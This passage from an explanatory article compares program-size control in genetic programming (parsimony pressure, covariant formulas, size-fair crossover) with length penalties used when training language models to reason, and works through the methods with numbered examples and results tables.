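|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Fitness 10, 50 working instructions | 190 | 6.2 |
| 0.01 | Fitness 7, 20 working instructions | 100 | 5.0 |
| 0.04 | Fitness 10, 50 working instructions | 95 | 2.4 |
| 0.04 | Fitness 7, 20 working instructions | 50 | 3.0 |

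Making the penalty four times as large halves the length of both programs, as the user wanted, but it also reverses their ranking, so the worse program spreads. The better program ranks lower because the penalty also applies to its 30 extra working instructions and the padding that protects them.

A penalty harms some runs more than others. In *Effects of Code Growth and Parsimony Pressure on Populations in Genetic Programming* (1998), Soule and Foster traced poor average results under parsimony pressure to a subset of populations that had failed. Suppose ten runs without a penalty all score 85. With a penalty, eight score 95 and two collapse to 10. The average falls to 78, although most of the runs improved. A user who can do several runs and keep the best would benefit from this penalty, but a user who can do only one would have a 20% chance of getting nothing useful.

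### Setting the penalty from the population

Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, avoid guessing c by calculating it afresh in every generation. They start from the size evolution equation, by which the expected change in average length is Cov(ℓ, f) / f̄. With the penalty, selection acts on f − cℓ, so that quantity takes the place of f:

expected change = Cov(ℓ, f − cℓ) / (f̄ − cℓ̄).

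The covariance of length with itself is its variance, so the top line splits into two parts:

expected change = [Cov(ℓ, f) − c × Var(ℓ)] / (f̄ − cℓ̄).

This is zero when

c = Cov(ℓ, f) / Var(ℓ).

The four programs in the earlier example of the size evolution equation had lengths of 10, 20, 30 and 40 and fitnesses of 1, 2, 2 and 3. The covariance of length and fitness was 7.5. The lengths differ from their average of 25 by 15, 5, 5 and 15, so their variance is (225 + 25 + 25 + 225) / 4 = 125, and c = 7.5 / 125 = 0.06.

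| Length | Fitness | Fitness after penalty | Share of parents before | Share of parents after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0.4 | 12.5% | 20% |
| 20 | 2 | 0.8 | 25% | 40% |
| 30 | 2 | 0.2 | 25% | 10% |
| 40 | 3 | 0.6 | 37.5% | 30% |

The average length of the parents is now 2 + 8 + 3 + 12 = 25, so the expected growth has fallen from 3.75 nodes to zero.

The value of c is also the slope of the best-fit line for fitness against length. Subtracting c × ℓ removes the part of fitness that length predicts, so selection favours programs that are fitter than expected for their length. As the last row of the table shows, the 40-node program is still the best at the task, but it now becomes a parent less often than a worse 20-node program. If its extra nodes make it better, keeping the average size constant slows the search.

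Calculating c also shows why a constant value is so hard to choose. For these four programs, small changes near 0.06 make a large difference:

| c | Expected change in average length |
|---|---|
| 0 | +3.75 |
| 0.02 | +3.33 |
| 0.04 | +2.50 |
| 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.065 | −1.67 |

The right value also changes during the run. Suppose that later on, all four lengths have a fitness of 3. The covariance is then zero, so no penalty is needed to prevent growth. With c still fixed at 0.06, the average length would shrink by 5 nodes in a single generation. Some of that shrinkage would be welcome, since it removes code that isn't improving fitness, but the same pressure continues even when the programs need all their remaining code.

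The user can also choose a target other than zero growth. To make the average length change by δ nodes, the equation gives

c = [Cov(ℓ, f) − δ × f̄] / [Var(ℓ) − δ × ℓ̄].

For growth of one node per generation, the example needs c = (7.5 − 2) / (125 − 25) = 0.055.

*GP Theory and its Applications* shows how closely real populations followed such targets. The runs lasted 500 generations and used the 6-input multiplexer task, in which two inputs determine which of the other four a program should output.

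| Name of run | Target for the average size |
|---|---|
| Constant | 150 nodes throughout |
| Sin | A wave between 100 and 200 nodes |
| Linear | 150 nodes plus one per generation |
| Limited | No control until the average reaches 250 nodes, then 250 |
| Local | No growth from one generation to the next |

The average size stayed under control in all five. The Local runs didn't bloat, but they drifted a little because the formula fixes only the expected change and small random errors accumulate. The results are strong evidence that a user can make the average size follow almost any path, including one that shrinks for part of the run. They measure only size, so they don't show how each path affects the chance of solving the problem.

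The derivation is exact only when selection is proportional to fitness. Tournament selection depends only on how programs rank, so subtracting 0.06 per node may change many rankings or none.

### Comparing fitness and size separately

Several methods never add fitness and size together, so they don't have to set how much fitness a unit of size is worth. One is lexicographic parsimony pressure, the rule from Lissovoi and Oliveto's survey in which size only breaks ties in fitness. It can't make a less fit program beat a fitter one, but it has little effect when ties are rare.

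For the same four programs in tournaments of two, the average parent has 30.6 nodes without the rule and 30 with it, because only the programs of 20 and 30 nodes tie. If all four were equally fit, the rule would reduce the average from 25 nodes to 18.75. The rule should therefore work well on Boolean tasks, where fitness is a count of right answers, and late in a run, when many programs have the same score. On a task with continuous errors, programs rarely tie unless the system rounds their scores.

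Double tournament selection favours smaller programs even when none tie on fitness. It holds several tournaments on fitness, then a second round among the winners that favours the smaller ones. Small programs still have to win on fitness first, which should make collapse less likely than with a strong linear penalty. *LLM-Meta-SR* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also surveys newer rules. Pareto tournament selection draws a group of programs and keeps each one that no other in the group matches or beats on both fitness and size. In the example, it would drop the 30-node program, because the 20-node one is equally fit and smaller, and keep the other three. Other methods add a preference for smaller programs to lexicase selection, which can select programs that do well on particular test cases even if their total score is mediocre.

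The Tarpeian method, which Poli introduced in 2003, gives a fitness of zero to a random share of the programs that are longer than average. The system doesn't run those programs, which saves computing time. In a large population with the same mix of lengths and fitnesses as the example, stopping growth would take a share of about 55%, and the system would skip more than a quarter of its fitness tests. Because the method discards programs without testing them, it may discard the best one in the population. A lower share makes this less likely but lets programs grow faster.

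Operator equalisation, which Dignum and Poli proposed in 2008, controls the whole distribution of program sizes. It sorts programs into bins by length and gives each bin a quota. A child enters the population only if its bin has room. In the later, dynamic version, bins whose programs are fitter on average get larger quotas, and a child that is fitter than every program in a full bin can still enter.

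For the four programs above, the quotas in a population of 1,000 would be 125, 250, 250 and 375. Programs can therefore keep growing as long as longer ones do better. Once all lengths do equally well, the quotas become equal and growth should stop. The quotas also prevent crossover from flooding the population with tiny programs, which is where growth begins according to the crossover-bias theory. Runs with operator equalisation are almost free of bloat, but the dynamic version has to test many children that it then rejects.

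### Size-fair crossover

Langdon's size-fair crossover does not change fitness or selection. It picks a subtree to delete from one parent in the usual way, then limits the size of the subtree from the other parent that replaces it. If the deleted subtree has n nodes, the replacement can have at most 2n + 1. A single leaf is always replaced by a single leaf. The method chooses among the allowed subtrees with probabilities that make the average change in size zero.

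Suppose the deleted subtree has 5 nodes, and the other parent offers subtrees of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 11 nodes. The method chooses the subtree of the same size with probability 1/5, or 20%. The shorter subtrees would remove 3 nodes on average and the longer ones would add 4. To keep the average change in size at zero, the method chooses a shorter one 46% of the time and a longer one 34% of the time.

This rule nearly eliminates removal bias, in which crossover removes a small piece of useless code and inserts a piece of any size. Langdon ran GP 50 times on each of four problems. Each run started from trees averaging about 14 nodes and lasted up to 50 generations. The table compares standard and size-fair crossover.

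| Problem | Runs solved, standard | Runs solved, size-fair | Final average nodes, standard | Final average nodes, size-fair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polynomial of degree 5 | 39 | 38 | 752 | 116 |
| Polynomial of degree 6 | 13 | 7 | 735 | 119 |
| 6-input multiplexer | 39 | 47 | 731 | 138 |
| 11-input multiplexer | 37 | 49 | 684 | 176 |

The final programs were about a quarter to a sixth of the size. Langdon also tried two other ways of creating the first population. Over all 600 runs with each crossover operator, size-fair crossover succeeded in 397 and standard crossover in 381. He concludes that the new operator doesn't harm the search. That is fair overall, but on the 11-input multiplexer the results depended heavily on the first population. Size-fair crossover succeeded in 43 runs and standard crossover in only 10 when the runs started from larger trees, but the counts were 18 and 36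 when they started from trees with an even spread of sizes.

Some growth remained, even though the operator doesn't change the average size. The size evolution equation implies that selection was favouring longer parents, and some of the growth may have been useful. Langdon suspects that inviable code accounts for the rest.

Other operators control size more bluntly. Hoist mutation replaces a subtree with a smaller piece of itself, and shrink mutation replaces it with a single leaf. Both make a program smaller unless the chosen subtree is already a leaf, so users mix them with operators that can add code.

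### Comparing the methods

Luke and Panait (2006), in *A Comparison of Bloat Control Methods for Genetic Programming*, combined a depth limit with nine other methods and tested them on four standard problems: the artificial ant, the 11-input multiplexer, five-input parity, and symbolic regression. Combining a depth limit with a size penalty generally worked better than using either alone. This makes sense, because the limit stops the few trees that grow very deep and the penalty acts on the rest.

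Luke and Panait asked which methods did best on each problem, and also which settings worked regardless of the problem. A method with an adjustable strength may come first on the problem it was tuned for and do badly on others with the same setting. A user with a new problem needs a method that works without much tuning, so the results for fixed settings are more useful. Zhang and colleagues credit double tournament selection with superior results on multiplexer and symbolic regression tasks.

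### Size and new inputs

Users also hope that smaller programs will do better on inputs outside the test cases. Nordin and Banzhaf compare two programs that give the right squares of 0, 1, 2 and 3. The longer one looks up stored answers and the shorter one computes x × x, so only the shorter one works for 4.

*On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It derives a limit on how much worse a formula can do on new data than on the training data. Part of that limit is the logarithm of the number of tree structures the search can choose from. With three operations and the leaves x and 1, there are 2,160 possible trees of 7 nodes and 653,184 of 11 nodes. The natural logarithms of these counts are 7.7 and 13.4, so this part of the limit grows roughly in proportion to size, much like a linear penalty.

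The argument concerns the maximum program size allowed, so it supports size limits more directly than a preference for a small program over a slightly larger one. It also gives only an upper bound on the gap, and a larger search space raises the risk of overfitting but doesn't guarantee it.

A user concerned about overfitting can make the strength of the penalty depend on it. *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* does this by comparing each program's fitness on the training data with its fitness on separate validation data. When programs that do well on the training data no longer do well on the validation data, the population is probably overfitting. The method relies on controlling program length to reduce overfitting, which may not work if a short formula has fitted the noise.

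*EvoSpeak* (2025), a paper on interpreting evolved heuristics, warns of the opposite risk, that strong size control may reduce the population's diversity or discard useful building blocks too early. In the earlier Cartesian GP example, deleting the inactive node would have lost the solution. But in Langdon's experiments, size-fair crossover solved slightly more runs and produced much smaller programs, so the risk evidently depends on how the method reduces size.

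### When language models propose the changes

Researchers now also run evolutionary searches in which a language model, instead of random crossover and mutation, produces the new programs. The model receives some of the existing programs and their scores and writes a modified or combined version. Because the model can understand code, one might expect its programs to contain less idle code.

Zhang and colleagues used a language model to design selection operators for symbolic regression, so each program in their population was a rule for choosing parents. They scored each rule by running symbolic regression with it on several datasets, which took hundreds of seconds on average. They found that without size control, the rules grew longer over the generations and accumulated redundant code, and the best score could stagnate. With size control, the rules were easier to interpret and the search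 worked better.

Bloated code also makes every later step of such a search take more computation, because the language model has to read the parents and write the whole child. The useful parts may be harder for the model to pick out too. Size control can therefore help the search itself in a way that it wouldn't help random crossover, which cuts code without interpreting it.

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) found much weaker growth. They analysed 121 runs of 100 steps each, using four search systems and five language models. The best program had a median of 1.33 times as many lines as the starting program on mathematical tasks, and about 1.0 times as many on programming-contest tasks.

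Those numbers are much smaller than the growth in Langdon's populations, which was about fiftyfold with standard crossover. But the best program on a mathematical task was typically only six edits away from the starting program, because most of the 100 steps did not contribute to it. Growth of 33% over six edits is about 5% per edit, compared with about 8% per generation in Langdon's runs. The comparison is rough because the two systems are very different, but it suggests that much of the gap comes from the small number of edits. The 33% is also not necessarily bloat, since the scores were improving at the same time.

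The contest programs may have stayed the same size because they started out large and the model could improve them by changing existing code. Zhang and colleagues' search began instead with rules that the model had written itself.

Language models do sometimes remove code, since pruning is one of the nine types into which Pelleriti and colleagues sorted the edits. Yet about 30% of the lines added during the searches were exact copies of lines that an earlier edit had deleted. Some of the restored lines may have been useful, but occasional pruning won't keep programs small if the search keeps restoring deleted code.

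### Choosing a rule

The least harmful rule is to break ties in favour of the smaller program, which suits problems where many programs have exactly the same score. At most, it removes idle code that might later have become useful. Where scores are continuous, double tournament selection or Poli and McPhee's formula is a better choice, because both still work when there are no ties. The formula gives much finer control over size, but users who want the best possible program should let the target size rise while longer programs are still clearly improving.

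In GP with ordinary subtree crossover, switching to size-fair crossover removes most of the growth without requiring a choice of fitness penalty per node. Langdon's results on polynomials and multiplexers support it, though the first population matters. When programs are slow to test, the Tarpeian method has the advantage of skipping some of the tests. A generous limit on depth or size is worth adding to any of these methods, provided the system doesn't replace oversized children with copies of their parents.

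A constant linear penalty is the riskiest of the common methods. It can work if the user tunes c for the problem and checks individual runs for collapse, since the average can hide both failures and gains. Nordin and Banzhaf recommend varying the pressure and suggest increasing it towards the end, when the population has already found good solutions and needs less spare code. They did not test this, but it fits their failed run, which used a constant penalty from the start. Whatever the penalty, the system should use the original fitness to decide whether a program has solved the problem, because shortening a program can be enough to raise its penalised score.

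## Penalising length in trained reasoning

Outcome-based reinforcement learning gives a right answer the same reward whether it took 100 tokens or 10,000, but longer responses are slower and more expensive to generate, so researchers often add a length penalty to the reward. Most of these penalties closely resemble GP rules for controlling program size, but they can behave differently because training compares responses in small groups.

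The simplest form subtracts a fixed amount for each token. *Making Small Language Models Efficient Reasoners* (2025) uses

r = R − α × L / L_max,

where R is the ordinary reward, L is the length of the response, L_max is the longest response allowed and α sets the strength of the penalty. This is GP's linear penalty, f − c × ℓ, almost unchanged. If R is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, any α below 1 keeps every right answer ahead of every wrong one.

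A length penalty causes a problem when all the answers to a question are wrong. Suppose α is 0.2, L_max is 2,000, and three wrong answers have 400, 800 and 1,200 tokens. Their rewards are −0.04, −0.08 and −0.12. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Reducing α to 0.002 would leave these advantages unchanged. In GP, three equally bad programs would also compete with better ones, and would mostly lose. GRPO compares the three answers only with each other, so training on a question the model can't solve teaches it to stop sooner.

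### Comparing right answers with each other

Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, penalise only right answers, and judge each one against the other right answers to the same question:

r = R × (1 − α × σ((L − μ) / s)).

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the right answers, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A 5,000-token answer to a hard question therefore isn't penalised just because easier questions take 500 tokens.

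With α = 0.2, three sampled answers might score as follows. The two correct answers average 800 tokens, and each is one standard deviation from that average.

| Answer | Length | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 400 | 1 − 0.2 × 0.27 = 0.946 | +0.52 |
| Wrong | 800 | 0 | −0.90 |
| Right | 1,200 | 1 − 0.2 × 0.73 = 0.854 | +0.38 |

Each answer's advantage here is its reward minus the average of the other two rewards. Arora and Zanette use this calculation instead of GRPO's formula. Without the length penalty, both right answers would get an advantage of +0.50.

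They don't divide by the standard deviation because doing so can make the length penalty too strong. If all three answers were right, the shortest and longest would get advantages of about +0.08 and −0.08 by their method. GRPO, which does divide, would give +1.22 and −1.22, whatever the value of α. When they tried the division with α at only 0.05, response length fell rapidly and accuracy fell too.

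This form resembles lexicographic parsimony pressure, in which size only decides between equally fit programs. But two methods can both answer a question correctly without being equally reliable. Suppose a careful method is right 80% of the time and its length is one standard deviation above the mean, while a hurried method is right 75% of the time and its length is one standard deviation below. Their average rewards are 0.80 × 0.854 = 0.68 and 0.75 × 0.946 = 0.71, so training favours the less accurate method. It would favour any hurried method of this length that was right more than about 72% of the time.

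Arora and Zanette prove that their penalty preserves accuracy, but only for an idealised model that can choose its response to each question separately, from a list that includes a correct one. The best policy for that model is always to give the shortest correct response, which would normally be the answer with no reasoning. A real model can't identify the correct response in advance.

Moonshot AI's model Kimi k1.5 scales the penalty by the range of lengths in the group. Each response gets

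λ = 0.5 − (L − L_min) / (L_max − L_min),

where L_min and L_max are now the shortest and longest lengths sampled for that question. A right answer receives λ on top of its usual reward. A wrong answer receives λ only when it is negative. The three answers in the table would score 1.5, 0 and 0.5.

This is closer in one respect to the lexicographic rule, which also prefers the shorter of two equally bad programs. That preference does little harm in GP, but *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) criticises it in training, because a model may raise its score simply by writing less. The paper reports that accuracy stays higher when the length penalty applies only to correct answers.

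A length penalty can make training discourage a right answer, even when only right answers are penalised. In an illustration in *DRPO* (2025), adding the penalty changes a right answer's advantage from 1 to −0.17. DRPO avoids this by using length only to divide the positive signal among right answers, with weights of exp((1 − L/C)/λ), where L is the answer's length, C is the maximum length and λ is a constant. With C = 2,000 and λ = 0.5, two right answers of 400 and 1,200 tokens would get 69% and 31% of the signal.

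On open-ended tasks, responses get graded scores and rarely tie. In one reward that *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) tests, the response with the shortest reasoning in its group gets a bonus if its quality score is at or above the group's 80th percentile. The closest GP rule is double tournament selection, where small programs have to win on fitness before their size helps them. The match is loose because this reward also includes an ordinary length term.

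### Targets and limits

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, put the desired length in the prompt. They add an instruction such as "Think for 800 tokens" to each question and use the reward

r = R − 0.0003 × |target − L|.

Missing the target by 1,000 tokens in either direction reduces the reward by 0.3. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model this way for 700 steps, with random targets between 100 and 4,000 tokens. On mathematics problems, its average output length was within about 3% of the target. On subjects outside its training, the length error was 20% to 40%. Its accuracy was about 1% below that of the same model trained without length instructions, mostly because of the AIME competition problems.

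Poli and McPhee's covariant method also lets the user choose a target size, but it controls the average program size in a population, and the programs never receive the target as an input. L1 controls the length of individual responses, and the user can choose a new target after training.

L1's formula can also reward filler directly. If the target is 3,600 tokens and the model answers correctly after 300, it loses 0.99 of its reward of 1. Aggarwal and Welleck's other version, L1-Max, treats the target as a soft maximum:

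r = R × clip(0.0003 × (target − L) + 0.5, 0, 1),

where "clip" keeps the value between 0 and 1. With a target of 800, the right answers of 400 and 1,200 tokens score 0.62 and 0.38, and a wrong answer scores 0. L1-Max matched the accuracy of the model trained without length instructions. According to the *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025), the Korean company Naver used both rewards in training its own reasoning model, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

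A hard limit is simpler still. *DLER* (2025) describes a version that gives zero reward to any response over a fixed length, just as some GP systems give oversized programs a fitness of zero. But an oversized program still has an output, while a trace that hits the limit has usually not reached an answer. A softer version starts penalising length shortly before the limit. For their text models trained with LUSPO, Liu and colleagues set the limit at 32,768 tokens and raised the penalty steadily to 0.3 over the last 4,096 tokens.

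Limiting the length of traces can work well without any training. Arora and Zanette cut off the traces of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B at various lengths. On AIME 2024, a limit of 16,000 tokens gave 54.3% accuracy with an average of 10,467 tokens, while training with a moderate length penalty gave 53.0% with an average of 10,802. Their conclusion that cutoffs perform poorly holds for a limit of 8,000 tokens, where accuracy fell to 39.0%, but not for a limit of 16,000.

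### Penalties that adapt

The Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) charges more per token on easy questions. Nohara and colleagues give its reward as

r = R − β × L × max(share of the group that is right, 1/G),

where G is the number of responses in the group. With 16 responses, each token costs 15 times as much on a question with 15 right answers as on a question with one.

*Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes another method, GRPO-λ, which penalises length only on the questions with the largest share of correct responses. *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025) found that GRPO-λ reached about 94% accuracy on AMC 2023, a set of American school competition problems, with roughly 5,000 tokens per response. A plain length penalty needed roughly 7,000 tokens.

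Penalties can also change as training progresses. *AALC* (2025) phases in the length reward as accuracy on validation questions approaches a target. *Shorten After You're Right* applies no length penalty until training accuracy is improving steadily, then penalises only right answers that are longer than the shortest right one by more than a set tolerance.

Nordin and Banzhaf suggested something similar for GP, with weak pressure at first and stronger pressure towards the end. Both approaches aim to avoid discarding material the search still needs. Early in training, a model may solve a hard problem only in rare, long attempts. If a penalty makes long attempts rarer before enough of them succeed, training has nothing to reinforce. At a 5% success rate, 16 attempts would all fail 44% of the time. A penalty that also applies to wrong answers would then push the model towards shorter attempts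 even though none had succeeded.

### What the penalties save

Arora and Zanette trained the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model for only 100 steps. The table gives the average number of tokens and the accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems, from easiest to hardest.

| Problems | Before training | Trained without a penalty | α = 0.1 | α = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,547; 92.0% | 1,271; 92.6% | 528; 90.3% | 133; 83.6% |
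| MATH-500 | 4,086; 93.2% | 3,416; 92.7% | 2,568; 91.0% | 1,678; 84.4% |
| AIME 2024 | 12,837; 56.3% | 11,800; 54.1% | 10,802; 53.0% | 8,798; 49.9% |

With α = 0.1, the model used 66% fewer tokens on GSM8K, and its accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points. On MATH-500 it used 37% fewer tokens and lost 2.2 points, while on the harder AIME problems it used only 16% fewer and lost 3.3 points. Some of these savings didn't come from the penalty, because training without one also shortened responses. Arora and Zanette attribute this to their software dividing each response's loss by its length. Compared with the model trained without a penalty, the penalised model used 58% fewer tokens on GSM8K, 25% fewer on MATH-500 and 8% fewer on AIME.

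Strengthening the penalty from α = 0.1 to α = 0.4 on MATH-500 saved another 890 tokens but lowered the score by 6.6 points, three times the drop from saving the first 1,518.

### Collapse

In longer training runs, a model can collapse, meaning that its responses become very short and its accuracy falls and stays down. In *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained the 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model for 1,200 steps with different rewards. It collapsed under all eight methods whose reward varied continuously with the length of wrong answers, but under only one of the other six.

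Training can appear to succeed before accuracy collapses. The model began with 88.8% accuracy on MATH-500 and 5,553 tokens per response. In one run, the length term for wrong answers was only a thirtieth of the size of the bonus for short right answers. After 400 steps, the model scored 87.8% with 2,879 tokens, about half the original length for a loss of one percentage point. After 600 steps it scored 76.0%, and by the end it scored 65.8% with 901 tokens.

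Dividing by the standard deviation keeps every GRPO advantage in a group of 16 below about 3.9, so advantages can't grow without limit as responses become similar in length, contrary to what Lee and colleagues argue. But the division does make a tiny penalty act at full strength when all the answers are wrong, which could explain why such a weak penalty was enough.

Their explanation also conflicts with the printed formula for that run, which gives shorter wrong answers the larger penalty. Either the formula contains a mistake or the explanation doesn't fit the run. A simpler reward, which subtracted 0.3 × L/L_max from every response's score, clearly penalised long wrong answers, and the model ended with 68.0% accuracy and 561 tokens.

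Penalising length only in right answers isn't completely safe either. Lee and colleagues trained two copies that way with different random seeds, and one collapsed to 59.6%. Soule and Foster found the same pattern in GP, where a penalty ruined some populations but not others. Arora and Zanette's runs may have avoided collapse because they were short or because they left out the division.

Lee and colleagues' own method, ACOER, gives a bonus for short correct answers and adjusts its size during training. The bonus grows in steps of 2% while accuracy holds up, and shrinks in steps of 5% when accuracy has dropped by 2 points or more. ACOER also measures length against a budget of 85% of the recent average length of correct answers, so the same percentage cut in length keeps roughly the same value as responses get shorter.

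| Problems | Before training | No length term | Fixed bonus, run that didn't collapse | ACOER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5,553; 88.8% | 4,091; 88.8% | 2,255; 84.4% | 2,134; 88.4% |
| MATH-Hard | 7,958; 76.4% | 6,277; 77.6% | 4,149; 70.9% | 3,509; 78.1% |
| OlympiadBench | 9,579; 55.3% | 7,982; 56.2% | 4,767; 33.2% | 5,177; 55.3% |

The run with a fixed bonus counts as stable by Lee and colleagues' definition. It lost only 4.4 points on MATH-500 but 22 on the olympiad problems, so a test on fairly easy problems can miss most of the damage.

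ACOER's results are much better, though they come from one small model. The model's accuracy fell from 78.4% to 74.6% on the hardest level of MATH-500 but rose on MATH-Hard, a set of 1,324 difficult problems, so the drop may be due to chance.

### Is there a best length?

Nohara and colleagues, whose comparison first appeared in February 2026, varied both the kind and the strength of the penalty. With the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, they found the peak in accuracy at an intermediate length, described earlier, on four sets of mathematics problems under three kinds of penalty: Arora and Zanette's, ALP and DRPO. They found a similar peak with ALP on two sets of programming problems.

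These results suggest that the amount of reasoning left matters more than the kind of penalty. Lee and colleagues found that the kind of penalty could decide whether a run collapsed. The two findings are compatible because, although ALP penalises long wrong answers, Nohara and colleagues may have stopped training too early to see a collapse. They stopped after 180 to 480 steps, and the runs that Lee and colleagues report in detail were still accurate at step 400.

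Nohara and colleagues also measured how often a response disagreed with the model's most common answer to the same question. In most of the cases they show, both very short and very long reasoning increased disagreement. Long reasoning scattered the answers from individual attempts, as described earlier, while short reasoning ended before the model had settled on an answer.

The best penalty strength differed between methods and models, and Nohara and colleagues leave finding it automatically to future work. In their experiments, one method, which filters responses by length, didn't shorten responses at all.

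### Borrowing the covariance formula

Poli and McPhee's formula for GP recalculates the size penalty each generation, so its natural counterpart is an adaptive length penalty. But the language-model methods adapt to different measurements than the formula does. According to *APR* (2026), one method sets its coefficient from the accuracy gap between the model and a reference model, and others use the share of correct answers in the group. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) is a little closer to the formula, with a length reward based on the number of correct answers and the variance in their length.

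None of these methods calculates its coefficient from the covariance of length and reward. Doing so is an untested suggestion, but the arithmetic is easy. If the penalised reward is R − c × L, Poli and McPhee's formula becomes

c = Cov(L, R) / Var(L).

In the earlier example of four traces with 100, 200, 300 and 400 tokens, only the two longest are right. The covariance is 50 and the variance is 12,500, so c is 0.004 per token.

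| Length | Answer | Penalised reward | Reward minus the average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Wrong | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| 200 | Wrong | −0.8 | −0.3 |
| 300 | Right | −0.2 | +0.3 |
| 400 | Right | −0.6 | −0.1 |

Average length would stop growing, as intended, but training would reinforce a wrong answer and discourage a right one. GP has the same problem, but it is more serious in trained reasoning because right answers often depend on longer reasoning.

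*SmartThinker* (2026) offers a possible safeguard. It gives right answers a length reward of zero or less, gives wrong answers none, and limits the coefficient to

λ ≤ (share of wrong answers) / (average length reward − lowest length reward),

so that no right answer falls below the group's average. Suppose the length rewards in the example are 0 for the 300-token answer and −1 for the 400-token one. The average is −0.25, so λ can be at most 0.5 / 0.75 = 0.67. Leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation, this would halve the expected growth. The limit has an odd consequence, though. When every answer is right it falls to zero, which rules out any length penalty on the questions where shortening would be safest.

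If somebody tests the covariance formula, it would make sense to calculate c over many questions, cap c in this way, and allow some growth in length while accuracy is still improving.

### Were the missing tokens useless?

Length penalties can remove many tokens with only a small loss of accuracy, at least on easy and moderately hard mathematics. Some of those tokens, though not necessarily all, plainly did nothing. When asked for 1 + 1, Arora and Zanette's 7-billion-parameter model originally wrote more than a page about fingers, Boolean algebra and Roman numerals. After training with α = 0.4, it added the numbers in three sentences.

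But a trained model writes a new trace, possibly using a different method, rather than cutting sentences from its old one. Aggarwal and Welleck compared L1 with S1, which interrupts the reasoning when the budget runs out. With budgets of 512 and 1,024 tokens, L1 was 20 to 25 percentage points more accurate. It had learned to do more with the same number of tokens, so its shorter traces don't show that the tokens in longer ones were useless.

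Token savings reveal little about accuracy. In Lee and colleagues' table, ACOER and the run with a fixed bonus saved nearly the same share of tokens on MATH-500 and OlympiadBench, but their accuracy on OlympiadBench differed by 22 points. The fixed bonus must have removed reasoning that the model needed or made the remaining reasoning less reliable.

*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tests the question more directly, using the 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A fixed penalty for every step severely reduced accuracy on AIME. Spreading a total penalty evenly across the steps gave an average accuracy of 53.4% with 4,676 tokens. Penalising steps according to how much they contributed gave the same accuracy with 3,486 tokens. Training could therefore have removed at least a quarter of the tokens that remained under the even penalty without lowering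 average accuracy.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes another targeted method, DeCS, which finds the shortest beginning of a trace that is enough for the right answer and penalises only what follows. This should protect necessary calculations, but it may still discourage useful checks, because a check that confirms a right answer falls in the penalised part.

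A penalty can also remove work that is redundant in training but necessary on another task. *side effects of length penalty in rl*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, describes training Qwen3-4B on mathematics with Arora and Zanette's reward. Accuracy on AIME 2025 held up. The experimenters then gave the model a long text containing one misspelt word and asked it to count the spelling errors. Before training, it checked the text word by word and was right in 94% of attempts. Afterwards it was right in 84%. In half of these later failures, which account for most of the increase, it had gone through the text by paragraph and found nothing. When told to work step by step, it went back to checking each word, so it had kept the ability but used it less often.

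The same post cites Arora and Zanette's finding that a model's average number of backtracks on MATH-500 fell from 19.14 to 6.39. Shorter traces naturally contain less backtracking, but in the post's own training runs the word "wait" also became rarer per token. Much of the lost backtracking was probably unnecessary, since a moderate penalty usually changes accuracy on MATH-500 little. But the model may need to backtrack on harder problems, where its first attempt is wrong more often.

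Zhai and colleagues' cutting test could help separate the two claims. Suppose that before training with the penalty, the model writes 100 steps and can give the right answer after 20. If the trained model writes 40 steps and still needs 20, the penalty has mostly removed steps that came after the answer was available. If it writes 40 and needs only 8, the model has also found a shorter route to the answer. Researchers would have to test hard problems as well as easy ones, and include attempts that went wrong at first, where checks matter most.

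## Shorter is not the same as readable

Size penalties can keep evolved programs small, and length penalties can cut reasoning traces by half. Many people want this partly to make programs and traces easier to understand. Nobody can read one of Langdon's million-node trees, so shortening helps in extreme cases. But among programs and traces of moderate length, size is a weak guide to readability, and pressure to be brief can make the result harder to follow.

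### Which formulas people can follow

Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, measured how well people understand the kind of formula symbolic regression produces. They generated 1,000 small random formulas and wrote an online survey about them. The questions covered a formula's output, its graph, and how it behaves as one variable changes, for example whether it stays bounded. They received 334 responses, each with eight answers and a confidence rating for every answer.

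A formula's readability score is the share of correct answers multiplied by the average confidence, as a percentage. Virgolin and colleagues grouped formulas with the same features and fitted an equation to 73 groups:

score = 79.1 − 0.2 × size − 0.5 × operations − 3.4 × functions − 4.5 × nestings.

Size is the number of nodes. "Functions" here are operations other than ordinary arithmetic, such as sine or square root. A nesting is one function applied directly to another. The table uses the equation to score a few formulas, counting sin(cos x) as one nesting.

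| Formula | Nodes | Predicted score |
|---|---|---|
| x² + x + 1, written with x × x | 7 | 76.2 |
| The same formula plus the intron (x − x) | 11 | 74.4 |
| Eight copies of x added together | 15 | 72.6 |
| sin x + cos x | 5 | 69.8 |
| sin(cos x) | 3 | 66.2 |

The shortest formula has the lowest score. Removing the intron from the perfect program in the toy run shortens it by four nodes but raises its score by only 1.8 points. Adding one more variable to a sum lowers the score by 0.9 points, while wrapping one more function around another lowers it by 8.6.

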